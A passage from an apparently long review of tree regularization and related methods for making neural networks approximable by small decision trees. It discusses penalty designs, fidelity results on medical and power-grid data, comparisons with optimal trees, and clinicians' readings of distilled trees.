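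A linear gate can also place a region boundary at an angle to the axes, which an ordinary tree would have to approximate in steps, using many tests. To keep the regions readable, Brüggenjürgen and colleagues offer a version of the gate with only two features, so the user can see all the regions on a plot. In their experiments, the method did better than single decision trees and random forests of similar complexity.

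*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) allows a region to use a linear or quadratic classifier instead of a tree, because trees are poorly suited to slanted or curved boundaries. The framework's accuracy was competitive with the trees-only version and with random forests, so the main gain is a better match between each region and its model. A quadratic classifier may naturally fit an elliptical boundary, but with ten features it has 55 separate variances and covariances per class, too many to work through by hand in reasonable time.

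Both methods replace the neural network, whereas tree regularization keeps it and changes how it trains. A similar gate could in principle choose the regions for a regional penalty. The gate and the network would then both change during training, so each surrogate network would have to estimate the average path length for a region whose boundaries were still changing. Learned regions would also lose the advantage Wu and colleagues value most, because a doctor may not recognize the groups an algorithm finds.

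## Can other training penalties make a network easy to approximate by a tree?

The surrogate network makes tree regularization slow and hard to tune. A penalty calculated directly from the weights can be differentiated without a surrogate. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) proposes such a penalty with the same aim, and training with it involves no tree. The penalty favors a pattern of weights that should make the decision boundary run parallel to the axes, so that a tree can copy it with few tests.

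### Sparse and orthogonal weights

Let Wₗ be the matrix of weights between layer l − 1 and layer l. Each column holds the incoming weights of one unit, called its weight vector. The L1-orthogonal penalty is

Ω(W) = λ₁ Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖₁ + λ_orth Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. The λ₁ term is the ordinary L1 penalty. In the λ_orth term, WₗᵀWₗ is the layer's Gram matrix, which lists the inner product of every pair of weight vectors, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two matrices are equal when every weight vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others.

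A unit's weighted sum changes only in the direction of its weight vector, so the line where the unit switches on is at right angles to that vector. If only one weight is nonzero, the line is parallel to an axis, like a test in a decision tree. The L1 term favors such vectors. But many units could then respond to the same feature, which would limit what the network can represent, and the orthogonality term discourages this. For a layer with two inputs and two units, the formula gives:

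| Weight vectors | L1 term | Orthogonality term | Boundaries of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | One vertical, one horizontal |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.8 | 0 | Two diagonals |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Two verticals |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | None |

The L1 term alone would shrink all the weights to zero, and the orthogonality term alone would not penalize the diagonals. When the two terms have equal strength, the vertical and horizontal pair ties with the all-zero layer for the lowest total penalty, and the choice between them then depends on the prediction loss.

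Schaaf and colleagues also tried other measures of the distance between the Gram matrix and the identity. The Frobenius norm, which is based on squared entries, gave similar results but was numerically less reliable. They rejected a measure based on determinants because its gradient requires inverting the Gram matrix, which fails when weight vectors are nearly parallel.

### Why the argument is strongest for the first layer

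Only the first layer takes the features as input. A second-layer unit has one weight for each first-layer unit, so if its weight vector is sparse, it depends on few of those units, but its boundary can be slanted. Suppose one first-layer unit passes on x₁, another passes on x₂, and the network outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The first layer is perfectly sparse and orthogonal, but the decision boundary is diagonal. Sparsity in later layers can still help because it limits how many features combine at any point on the boundary.

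The orthogonality term also has a problem when a layer has more units than inputs. In the network for the parabola task, the first layer has 100 units but only 2 inputs, and at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be mutually orthogonal. The lowest possible value of the term for that layer is 98, which occurs when, for example, two units have orthogonal weight vectors of length 1 and the other 98 have only zero weights. A strong penalty therefore pushes the layer toward two working units. The shape of the boundary then depends on later layers, where the argument about axes is weaker.

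This may be partly why the penalty did poorly on the parabola. Schaaf and colleagues themselves point to the small number of features and the method's need for classes that can be separated by roughly axis-parallel boundaries. Tree regularization also prefers such boundaries, but it measures the effect of all the layers together.

### The comparison with tree regularization

Schaaf and colleagues compared their penalty with tree regularization, L1 alone, orthogonality alone and ordinary decision trees. They used the parabola task and seven public data sets. The networks had one to three hidden layers, with at most 210 hidden units in total. For tree regularization, they used the same surrogate design as Wu and colleagues.

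Tree regularization gave usable results on only three of the eight data sets. On the other five, raising the regularization strength did not reliably lower the APL. The researchers suggest that the two networks have so many adjustable parameters that training can go wrong in too many ways.

The AUC and APL results are plots without error bars. On the parabola, only tree regularization combined high accuracy with a short tree. On the iris data, the two penalties were about equally good. Schaaf and colleagues report that L1-orthogonal networks did best on the remaining data sets, leading L1 and ordinary trees by a little on breast cancer and by much more on diabetes diagnosis, Titanic survival and mushrooms. Orthogonality alone did not shorten the trees much on any real data set.

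To compare fidelity, they took the shortest tree from each method whose network matched the AUC of an unpenalized one. They then repeated the training on five random splits of the data:

| Data set | Examples | L1-orthogonal | L1 | Tree penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 500 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 150 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
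| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 0.90 | 0.87 | – | 0.86 |
| Titanic survival | 891 | 0.94 | 0.93 | – | 0.89 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.98 |
| Adult income | 48,842 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | 0.94 |
| Hospital readmission | 100,000 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.81 |

On the three data sets where both penalties worked, their fidelities differ by at most 0.02. Each iris test set has 30 flowers, so a difference of 0.02 is less than one flower per split. L1-orthogonal networks had higher fidelity than plain L1 networks on only three of the seven data sets with figures for both, although the abstract claims higher fidelity than other regularizers. The clearest gain was on hospital readmission, where fidelity rose from 0.81 with no penalty to 0.92.

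The difference in computing time is much larger. Training with the tree penalty took 2,842 seconds on the parabola, 18 on iris and 471 on breast cancer, compared with 43, 0.6 and 6.4 seconds with the L1-orthogonal penalty. The L1-orthogonal penalty was therefore 30 to 73 times faster. It has two strengths to tune, so trying ten values of each takes 100 runs instead of ten, but the whole search would still be three to seven times faster.

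Schaaf and colleagues also checked whether different training runs lead to the same explanation. They trained ten L1-orthogonal networks from random starting weights, fitted a tree to each, and counted the test examples on which all ten trees agreed:

| Data set | Shortest trees | Medium trees | Longest trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 70% (APL 2.4) | 100% (APL 4.7) | 100% (APL 7.9) |
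| Mushrooms | 90% (APL 1.4) | 93% (APL 6.4) | 100% (APL 14) |
| Adult income | 82% (APL 1.7) | 88% (APL 16) | 92% (APL 39) |
| Hospital readmission | 84% (APL 3.9) | 59% (APL 16) | 87% (APL 57) |

Agreement among all ten trees is a strict standard, since all ten would agree on only about 82% of cases if each independently departed from the common answer on 2%. Still, the shortest trees agreed least on three of the four data sets, although they had the highest fidelity on all four. A short tree can therefore describe its own network almost perfectly even when another training run would produce a different rule. Schaaf and colleagues did not measure this agreement for tree regularization, so their experiment doesn't show which penalty gives more stable explanations.

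They also question whether the shortest tree is the best one. One of their mushroom trees tests only whether the mushroom is odorless, and its network has an AUC of 0.88. Another has an APL of 6.1, and its network has an AUC of 0.97. They prefer the larger tree because it shows how several features combine. But if the simpler network responds only to odor, the one-test tree fully describes the network's answers, and the objection applies to the network, which has become too simple for the task.

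Schaaf and colleagues, who ran this comparison, had less reason to tune tree regularization than their own competing penalty, though they did report the parabola result, which favors tree regularization. They also worked from the 2018 paper, before Wu and colleagues published their remedies for noisy surrogates in 2021. In the 2021 article, Wu and colleagues trained tree-penalized networks on the income data, one of the five data sets where Schaaf and colleagues had failed to do so, although F1 scores fell quickly as the penalty grew. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the original method was hard for outsiders to use. It is weak evidence about which penalty gives more accurate networks when both work, because only three small data sets allow that comparison.

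The APL penalty also has an advantage that none of these data sets tests. Its tree can use features other than the network's inputs, such as the brightness of boxes in an image. The L1-orthogonal penalty doesn't allow this. On raw pixels, it would favor units that each respond to a single pixel, which wouldn't help a reader much.

### Predicting whether a power grid stays stable

After a fault such as a short circuit, the generators in a power grid may fall out of step with one another, and operators need to know quickly whether this will happen. Ren, Xu and Zhang applied tree regularization, using the APL penalty itself, to this problem in a 2022 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*. They used a standard test grid modeled on New England's, with 10 generators and 39 junctions (buses).

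*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, cites that paper's results as 95% accuracy for the network, 90% for the tree and about 87% fidelity. These figures imply that the two models made mostly different mistakes. If they disagree on 13% of cases and have error rates of 5% and 10%, both are wrong on only 1%.

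Wang and colleagues simulated 2,000 faults on a simplified regional grid in China with 15 generators and 85 buses, and kept a quarter for testing. Their recurrent network takes 515 measurements as input. It reached 97.3% accuracy, but the tree fitted to it reached only 75.0%, and fidelity was 76.1%. They do not give the share of stable cases, so it is unclear how much better the tree was than always predicting the more common outcome.

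They made three changes:

- The tree receives extra features taken from the equations for a very simple grid with two generators and three buses. Examples are the sine of a generator's angle and the product of voltage and load at a bus. The network still receives only the original measurements.
- The tree is a regression tree, which predicts the network's probability instead of its yes or no.
- The training loss includes the average depth of this tree, estimated by a surrogate network.

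The first of these applies the lesson of the slanted boundary, which one test can reproduce if the tree has the right feature. Here are the main results, with the version labeled "standard tree penalty" following Ren and colleagues:

| Penalty | Strength | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.01 | 97.3% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| L2 | 10 | 87.8% | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| L1 | 0.1 | 89.9% | 75.9% | 80.7% |
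| Standard tree penalty | 1 | 93.1% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Depth penalty, expert features | 0.01 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Depth penalty, expert features | 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Depth penalty, expert features | 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |

At a strength of 1, the new method lowered network accuracy by three percentage points and raised fidelity by 21. The standard tree penalty lowered accuracy by about four points and raised fidelity by nearly 18. The standard penalty's result is the best for tree regularization from outside the original group, and it comes from researchers who were using the method as a baseline to beat. In the last row, the tree almost perfectly matches a network that is wrong more often than right.

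The expert features, though named in the paper's title, contribute relatively little to fidelity. With the depth penalty at a strength of 0.01, removing them lowered fidelity from 84.7% to 82.9%. Removing the changes that Wang and colleagues made to the surrogate's training had a similar effect, lowering it to 83.1%. Raising the penalty's strength to 1 increased fidelity by over 12 points.

Those changes to the surrogate deal with the same shortage of training pairs that Wu and colleagues faced. By their count, the target network has 126,452 weights. The surrogate's first hidden layer has 1,000 units, so it has about 126 million parameters in total. When they had fewer than 20 pairs, Wang and colleagues created more by adding random noise to the target network's weights and fitting a new tree each time. Later in training, they gave old pairs much less influence than recent ones. The extra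 pairs reduced the surrogate's average error from 1.12 to 0.72 tests. Noise from a Dirichlet distribution worked equally well.

Several gaps limit what these results show about readable explanations. The test set has 500 cases, so the accuracy lead of 1.2 points over the standard tree penalty amounts to six cases. Neighboring penalty strengths differ by a factor of ten, which makes it hard to compare methods at equal fidelity. The results tables also omit the depth of the finished trees, although the penalty is meant to reduce depth. Wang and colleagues report that the expert features appear about 13 times in an average rule at the end of training. If a rule is one path through the tree, an average path has at least 13 tests, more than the ten that Wu and colleagues consider readable.

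Fidelity here also measures only agreement on the final yes or no, even though the tree imitates probabilities, which is harder. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, proves a result that helps explain the difference. He studies networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, and measures a function's complexity by the size of the weights needed to represent it. A tree's output jumps at each boundary, and no such network with finite total weight size can reproduce the jump. But a smooth score of finite complexity can cross the cut-off exactly at the edges of a box. A network with small weights can therefore give the same yes-or-no answers as a simple tree, even when its probabilities are very different from the tree's.

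### Training for local explanations

In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb and colleagues (2020) trained networks so that a linear model, like those LIME uses as explanations, could approximate them near a given input. For a training example, their method draws random inputs nearby, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on them, and adds the linear model's squared error to the loss. The best linear fit has an exact formula, so this penalty has a gradient and needs no surrogate.

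*Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee et al., 2019) describes training as a cooperative game between a predictor and a set of simple explainers. Each explainer belongs to a chosen family, such as decision trees, and is fitted to match the predictor around one example. The predictor is trained to predict accurately and to reduce the remaining mismatch. It can still follow a complicated rule overall, because it only has to be close to a simple explainer within each neighborhood.

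Both approaches fix the form of the explanation and penalize its disagreement with the network, while tree regularization penalizes the explanation's size. Their explanations are also local, so neither approach produces one tree that covers all inputs.

### Is the APL penalty still in use?

The 2024 power-grid paper appears to be the most recent published work that trains a network with a penalty on the path length of its tree. Schaaf has also turned to a different approach, co-writing the 2022 method that replaces the network with a mixture of decision trees. In 2026, researchers are still working on the broader idea of training a model so that a simpler model or an outside tool can handle it, but the new methods use penalties with exact gradients or build the tree into the model.

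In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trains networks for an optimization solver, a program that searches for the input with the best predicted output. The networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The solver has to consider both cases for every unit unless it can prove that only one occurs. For example, a unit whose sum always lies between −3 and −1 is always off, so the solver can ignore it. Tsay calculates lower and upper bounds for each sum, layer by layer, and penalizes the distance between them. The penalty needs no learned estimate because the bounds vary smoothly enough with the weights for gradient descent.

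On one standard test function, the solver failed to finish within 30 minutes for an unpenalized network with five layers of 25 units. With a weak penalty, it took 1.7 seconds on average. The weak penalty also lowered the average test error of networks this size by 22% over three such functions. A penalty ten times stronger cut the solving time to 0.23 seconds but raised the average error by 75%. With an L1 penalty, the solver took about 2 seconds, but the average error was 33 times that of the unpenalized networks. The solver's running time is a more direct measure of success than the APL.

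Sparse weights fit more naturally inside trees. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, a 2026 paper on bridge maintenance, uses "soft" trees, in which each test is a weighted sum of all the features. An L1 penalty shrinks the weights during training. A test left with one feature becomes an ordinary decision-tree test, and a test left with none can be removed. The first-layer argument for L1-orthogonal networks applies at every level of these trees, because every test takes the original features as input.

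*TreePIN²* (2026) instead starts from a decision tree and uses it to set a network's initial weights. Each hidden unit initially represents one path through the tree and is active to the extent that an input meets the conditions on that path. The initial output weights come from the predictions at the leaves. Training then adjusts all the weights to reduce the prediction error. The loss doesn't penalize departures from the original tree, so describing the trained network may take a much larger tree.

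## Why keep the network if its tree can be read?

If a small tree can closely imitate the target network, the network may be unnecessary. A hospital that wants a readable model could use the distilled tree instead, and the path through the tree would be the exact reason for each prediction. A reader raised this objection in a 2019 comment on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post that discusses tree regularization. The post's writer replied that the hope is to combine a network's performance with an interpretation people can understand, and conceded that tree regularization does not achieve this.

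Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally against explaining an opaque model with a simpler one. A simpler model that matched the opaque one perfectly could replace it. If it matches only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and people who don't know which ones are wrong have little reason to trust any of them. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one.

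The objection poses a dilemma for tree regularization. If the distilled tree is nearly as accurate as the network, people should use the tree instead. If it is much less accurate, its predictions must often differ from the network's, so it misdescribes the network.

### How far apart the accuracies can be

A short calculation shows how closely the two halves of the dilemma are connected. When the network and the tree agree on a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases add nothing to the difference in accuracy. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let F be the fidelity, a the share of all test cases where only the network is right, and b the share where only the tree is right. Then

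a + b = 1 − F

network accuracy − tree accuracy = a − b

Neither share can be negative, so the two accuracies differ by at most 1 − F. With more than two classes, the models can disagree even when both are wrong, which makes a + b smaller than 1 − F, but the limit still holds.

The power-grid results in *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* come close to this limit. Without a tree penalty, the network was 22.3 points more accurate than its tree, and the two disagreed on 23.9% of cases. Solving the equations gives a = 23.1% and b = 0.8%, so the network was right in about 29 of every 30 disagreements. The tree described the network poorly and would also have been a poor replacement for it.

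At a fidelity of 90%, the network and its tree disagree on 10% of inputs, so the network can be at most 10 points more accurate, and only if it is right in every disagreement. If it is right in 70% of them and the tree is right in the rest, the network's lead is 4 points.

Even a tree that is nearly as accurate as the network may not be an adequate replacement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients die, and a network predicts death for 50 patients, 30 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 96%. A tree with no tests that always predicts survival is 95% accurate and agrees with the network on 95% of patients, but it misses every death. Whether the tree can replace the network therefore depends on which errors matter to the user. A tree also gives only one risk estimate per leaf, so it may rank patients much less finely than the network.

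### When the network and the tree disagree

Wu and colleagues argue for keeping the network because it can do better on hard cases that a small tree handles badly. They also suggest that a user can run both models on each case, rely on the tree's explanation when the models agree, and take more care when they don't. This partly answers Rudin's complaint, because the user knows which predictions the tree fails to reproduce.

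Both replies depend on which model is right when the network and the tree disagree. Wu and colleagues report AUC and fidelity, which are not enough to work this out, but Wang and colleagues published accuracies for the power grid that are. The table applies the two equations to four of their networks.

| Penalty | Strength | Cases with disagreement | Network's error rate when they agree | Network's error rate when they disagree |
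|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.01 | 23.9% | 2.5% | 3% |
| L2 | 10 | 4.3% | 9.3% | 77% |
| Standard tree penalty | 1 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 16% |
| Depth penalty, expert features | 1 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 21% |

The last two rows support the reply about hard cases, since the network was right in about four of every five disagreements. The numbers are small, though, as 2.9% of 500 test cases is only 14 or 15. In the second row, where the L2 penalty was strong, the tree was instead right in most disagreements and was more accurate overall.

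Disagreement is a useful warning in the last two rows, where the network is wrong in 16–21% of the cases on which the tree disagrees with it, compared with about 5–6% of all cases. But it flags few of the network's errors. In the last row, the network is wrong on 5.7% of all cases, and the tree disagrees with it on only 0.6%. In about nine out of ten errors, the tree gives the same wrong answer, with a readable reason for it. This is partly because the penalty makes the two models more alike, which leaves fewer errors that only one of them makes.

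The network works better as a check on the tree. In the last two rows, when the two disagree, the tree is wrong about four times in five. These disagreements include 46% of the tree's errors with the standard penalty and 31% with the depth penalty. Grid operators could therefore use the tree for routine decisions and have a person review the cases where the network disagrees. This is a good reason to keep the network, although Wu and colleagues intended a different role for it.

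If the network makes the decisions, it can improve on the tree only where the two disagree, because the tree alone would have given the same answer everywhere else. In those cases, the tree cannot explain the network's decision. *Search versus design*, a 2020 essay about building systems that people can understand, makes this criticism of tree regularization. A person may most want to know why the network departs from the tree.

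Rudin argues that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, for example, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Networks have a clearer advantage on images, but a distilled tree is readable only if its features mean something to the reader. Tree regularization therefore works best on the kind of data where, according to Rudin, a network is least likely to be needed.

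The power-grid results are some evidence against Rudin's generalization, because the inputs were familiar physical quantities and the unpenalized network still beat its tree by 22 points. However, that tree was fitted to the network's predictions, and one fitted directly to the true outcomes might have done better.

### The network as a route to a better tree

Another commenter on the 2019 post suggested using the method to train decision trees. Gradient descent works well on networks, so a researcher could train a network, extract an accurate tree from it and then use the tree without keeping the network.

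A distilled tree could plausibly be better than one fitted directly to the data. Real labels are noisy, and two nearly identical patients may have different outcomes. A few unusual cases can lead CART's greedy search to choose poor splits. A network that has learned the general pattern makes the same prediction for similar patients, which makes the best splits easier to find. In the 1996 experiments with TREPAN, the extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although TREPAN's richer tests may account for some of the difference.

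This advantage disappears if the network has memorized the noise. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán point out in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* that large networks usually make very few errors on their training data. Their predictions are then almost identical to the labels, so a tree fitted to the predictions will be much like one fitted to the labels. Distillation may therefore help only if a penalty stops the network from memorizing.

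Wu and colleagues tested the idea on one task, predicting vasopressor use in patients with sepsis. They compared the distilled trees of globally and regionally penalized networks with CART trees fitted to the true labels. The distilled trees reached a higher AUC at a lower APL, especially at medium path lengths. They performed similarly to their networks when the penalties were strong, but were less faithful to them when the penalties were weak.

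The result is encouraging for distillation, but it covers only one outcome in one data set. Wu and colleagues show it in a plot without error bars and don't state the size of the gain. The result also strengthens the case for using the tree alone, because the trees came closest to their networks' performance when their paths were short enough for people to read.

### Is CART a fair rival?

If the tree is the final product, it should be compared with trees from the best available fitting methods, not just CART, which dates from 1984. Rudin questions whether comparing CART with a 2018 deep network can fairly show that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin also says that greedy methods such as CART might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

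The alternative is to search all possible trees for the one that minimizes

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a fixed penalty per leaf, as in cost-complexity pruning. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, solves a version of this problem for lists of if-then rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find the best list, which has three rules and predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The rules use only age, sex and previous offenses, yet their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors that US courts use. COMPAS is not a neural network, so this comparison doesn't show that simple rules can match one.

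Another reason to search for a tree directly is that a small, accurate one must exist whenever tree regularization produces an accurate network and a small, faithful tree. Suppose a penalized network is 93% accurate on its training data and agrees with a seven-test tree on 97% of it. By the limit above, the tree is at least 90% accurate on that data. An exact search over seven-test trees would find one that fits the training data at least as well, although it might do worse on new data.

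Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, conclude that because many equally good models exist, researchers can choose one that is interpretable in itself. This is a broader conclusion than Wu and colleagues draw from the same fact.

The practical obstacle is the size of the search. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for a major class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but that large problems are still hard. For a data set like the sepsis records, with about 100,000 rows and 35 features, training a network first might still be the more practical way to find a good tree.

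The benefit of exact search is also modest on average. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (2024) compares optimal trees with greedy ones on 109 public data sets. CART without a depth limit had the highest average test accuracy, but it was only slightly more accurate than optimal trees with at most five levels, and its trees were five times larger. The main advantage of optimal trees is therefore better accuracy at the same size. An early study from 2017 found a gain over CART of one to two percentage points, while some later studies found optimal trees less accurate on new data. Rudin notes that one company's optimal-tree software was often no better than CART.

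Even a small gain at equal size matters, because tree regularization is meant to produce short trees. A tree with five levels has an average path length (APL) of at most 5, well within the group's limit of 10.

Gradient descent can train trees too, if each test is "soft", meaning it sends an input down both branches with different weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán consider this a poor way to get a readable tree, because every input passes through the whole tree and replacing the soft tests with ordinary ones afterwards lowers accuracy considerably. They write that fitting a tree with ordinary tests from the start works better.

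Their preferred method, Tree Alternating Optimization, starts with a complete tree and improves its tests in turn:

1. Hold the rest of the tree fixed and find, for each training example that reaches a test, which branch leads to the better prediction.
2. Adjust the test so that it sends as many examples as possible down their better branch.
3. Repeat this for the other tests, working from the bottom of the tree to the top, and then start again.

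Unlike CART, the method can revise an early split after later ones have changed. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe its trees as smaller and much more accurate than CART's, citing earlier experiments. Carreira-Perpiñán co-developed the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

In an image classifier, the early layers turn pixels into more useful features and the later layers use those features to choose a class. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also use these trees to replace the later layers, while keeping the early ones. The tree then makes the decision itself, so a reader doesn't have to worry that it disagrees with the classifier. But each test in the tree uses a weighted sum of the outputs of several units, so the reader still has to find out what those units respond to.

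Wu and colleagues compared tree regularization only with CART trees, either one for all inputs or one per region. Schaaf and colleagues also used ordinary decision trees as their baseline. These studies therefore cannot show whether, at the same APL, a distilled tree is more accurate than an optimal tree or one trained with Tree Alternating Optimization. If it is no more accurate, training a network first is unnecessary.

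### What doctors made of the trees

Wu and colleagues asked a doctor to read distilled trees on three occasions. On the first, a specialist in sepsis treatment looked at trees from a globally penalized network. The trees helped him understand what the network might be doing and decide whether to trust it. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it used the concentration of inhaled oxygen, the breathing rate, and blood levels of carbon dioxide and oxygen, which all reflect how well a patient is breathing.

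The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for other young patients with it. Wu and colleagues write that these predictions led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training.

A simpler explanation is that the labels on the published trees are reversed. The mortality tree assigns "died" to 27,606 records of patients aged 64 or under whose urea and platelet levels suggest no serious organ failure, and "survived" to all 31,835 records of older patients with urea above about 24, a possible sign of kidney trouble. The ventilation tree also looks reversed. As printed, it predicts no ventilation for any patient with reduced consciousness, but ventilation for most alert patients who need little extra oxygen. A regional ventilation tree in the same article has the opposite,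 medically sensible rule for consciousness.

Swapping yes and no would make the rules in both trees sensible, so a mistake in drawing them is likely. That mistake would not explain everything, because the corrected mortality tree would predict death for 65% of the records, which seems too many. If the specialist saw the trees as printed, he approved the ventilation tree's measurements without noticing that its predictions were backwards, which suggests that people can recognize familiar features in a tree without checking its logic.

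On the second occasion, the intensive care doctor read the nine regional sepsis trees, three for each severity group. The groups helped him relate the network to his own categories of patients, including those unlikely to need treatment. He confirmed that consciousness should be a key factor for ventilation, and that the vasopressor trees fitted the situations in which doctors would choose those drugs over alternatives such as fluids.

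He also suggested moving the test for oxygen higher up in the ventilation tree, to see its effect more clearly. Because the sedation and ventilation trees looked similar, he proposed new regions based on both severity and whether the patient was on a ventilator. The new regions would require retraining the network, but moving the oxygen test might not, since differently arranged trees can give the same answers.

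A physician who specializes in HIV treatment read the regional HIV trees. He could follow their logic and confirmed the relationship they showed between the amount of virus in the blood and the risk of death. Wu and colleagues also report his remark that the mortality trees contain several more drugs for patients with weaker immune systems, who tend to need more aggressive treatment. The published trees show the opposite. The tree for the high-mortality group, which they associate with weaker immunity, tests for one drug, the middle tree for two, and the low-mortality tree for three. The record counts in these trees also look partly copied, so the published versions may not be the ones he read.

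Wu and colleagues themselves interpret an earlier HIV tree, which predicts trouble taking the drugs as prescribed. The tree relies on the amount of virus at the start and the number of previous treatments. They connect this with medical studies in which patients with more virus became ill faster and needed more complicated drug combinations, which are harder to keep taking. This tree's labels are also inconsistent, because two leaves with the same majority answer have opposite labels.

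At most three doctors took part, one on each occasion, and none of the readings was a controlled study. Wu and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately the doctors could work out a prediction, or compare the distilled trees with CART trees of the same size. The readings suggest that specialists can engage with small trees and propose useful changes. However, the doctors could have done the same with a tree that was not distilled from a network, so their comments are not evidence for keeping the network. A more informative experiment would give doctors some correct trees and some with deliberately reversed branches, and count how many of the reversals they found.

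## Do the trees show what the network computes?

A distilled tree can match its target network in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

1. The tree and the network give the same answers on test data.
2. They give the same answers on every possible input.
3. The tests in the tree correspond to steps in the network's own computation.

Tree regularization directly supports only agreement between the tree and the network on data like the training data. The average path length (APL) depends only on the network's yes-or-no outputs on the reference inputs, and the surrogate network uses the weights only to estimate the APL. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees*, call this kind of method "pedagogical" and contrast it with "decompositional" methods, which build rules from the weights and hidden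 units.

Wu and colleagues sometimes overstate what their results show. They write that the method trains networks to "expose prediction logic", and that a user can tell whether a prediction is "simulable" by checking whether the tree agrees. Agreement shows that a person can reach the network's answer by following the tree, but not that the network reached it the same way.

### Fidelity and the constant answer

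Wu and colleagues report that fidelity with the global penalty ranges from 0.81 for death in hospital to 0.93 for the onset of AIDS across twelve prediction tasks. With the regional penalty, it ranges from 0.88 to 0.91 across six data sets. In the 2018 paper, they conclude that the tree's paths "will be trustworthy in a majority of cases".

These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often the network gives its more common answer, because a tree with no tests would already match all of those cases. The counts printed in the group's sepsis trees make this comparison possible. For death within 90 days, the network gives the same label to 94,394 of 100,852 records, so a constant answer agrees with it on 93.6%. The first three columns of figures below come from the printed counts:

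| Outcome | Agreement, constant answer | Agreement, printed tree | Share of the constant answer's disagreements that the tree removes | Published fidelity (other networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 65.0% | 97.6% | 93% | 81% |
| Death within 90 days | 93.6% | 97.9% | 67% | 88% |
| Ventilation | 85.1% | 98.0% | 87% | 90% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | 98.4% | 99.0% | 38% | 93% |

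For death within 90 days and for vasopressor dose, the published fidelity is lower than the agreement a constant answer would reach. But the two figures describe different networks, so they don't prove that the trees did worse than a constant answer would have. The published scores come from networks with 50 recurrent units, while the printed trees imitate a network with 100. Wu and colleagues also don't give the regularization strength behind the scores. The smaller networks may have given their rarer answer more often, in which case a constant answer would have matched them less often.

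The published scores use test data, and the printed counts probably come from the training records. But with at least 1,000 records in every leaf, overfitting is unlikely to explain the gap between 97.6% and 81%. The right constant-answer baseline for the published scores is therefore unknown, although reporting it would have required only one more column.

The regional sepsis trees vary in the same way. For ventilation in the most severely ill patients, the one-test tree matches all of the network's answers, while a constant answer matches 71%. For sedation in the least ill patients, a three-test tree matches 93.4%, barely more than the 92.2% for a constant answer.

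The HIV trees are harder to reconcile with the reported scores. The published fidelity for predicting trouble taking the drugs is 0.90, but the counts in the printed tree imply that it agrees with the network on only 63.5% of 73,885 records. Always giving the same answer would agree on 54.0%. The tree also has leaves of 57 and 426 records, although the group set the minimum to 1,000. It may come from a different procedure, or its counts may show the true labels instead of the network's answers. In the regional tree for the middle mortality group, all ten leaves have the same majority answer, so none of its nine tests changes the prediction. The counts in that tree look partly copied, so the original may have been better.

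A distilled tree could also match its network closely but lose the accuracy that sets the network apart from simpler models. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes this failure in some linear models trained to mimic neural networks. In several cases, these linear models did substantially worse than ones trained directly on the data.

### Where a network can stay complicated

A network can have a low APL and high fidelity and still behave in complicated ways that the penalty does not capture, including within individual leaves of the tree. In the printed ventilation tree, all 1,967 records on which the tree's and network's predictions differ fall in four leaves. Those leaves hold 5,087 records, or 5% of the data, so the predictions differ on 39% of the records there. The leaves are too small for CART to split again, so the network's predictions within them could follow any pattern without raising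 the APL, as long as CART's other splits stay the same.

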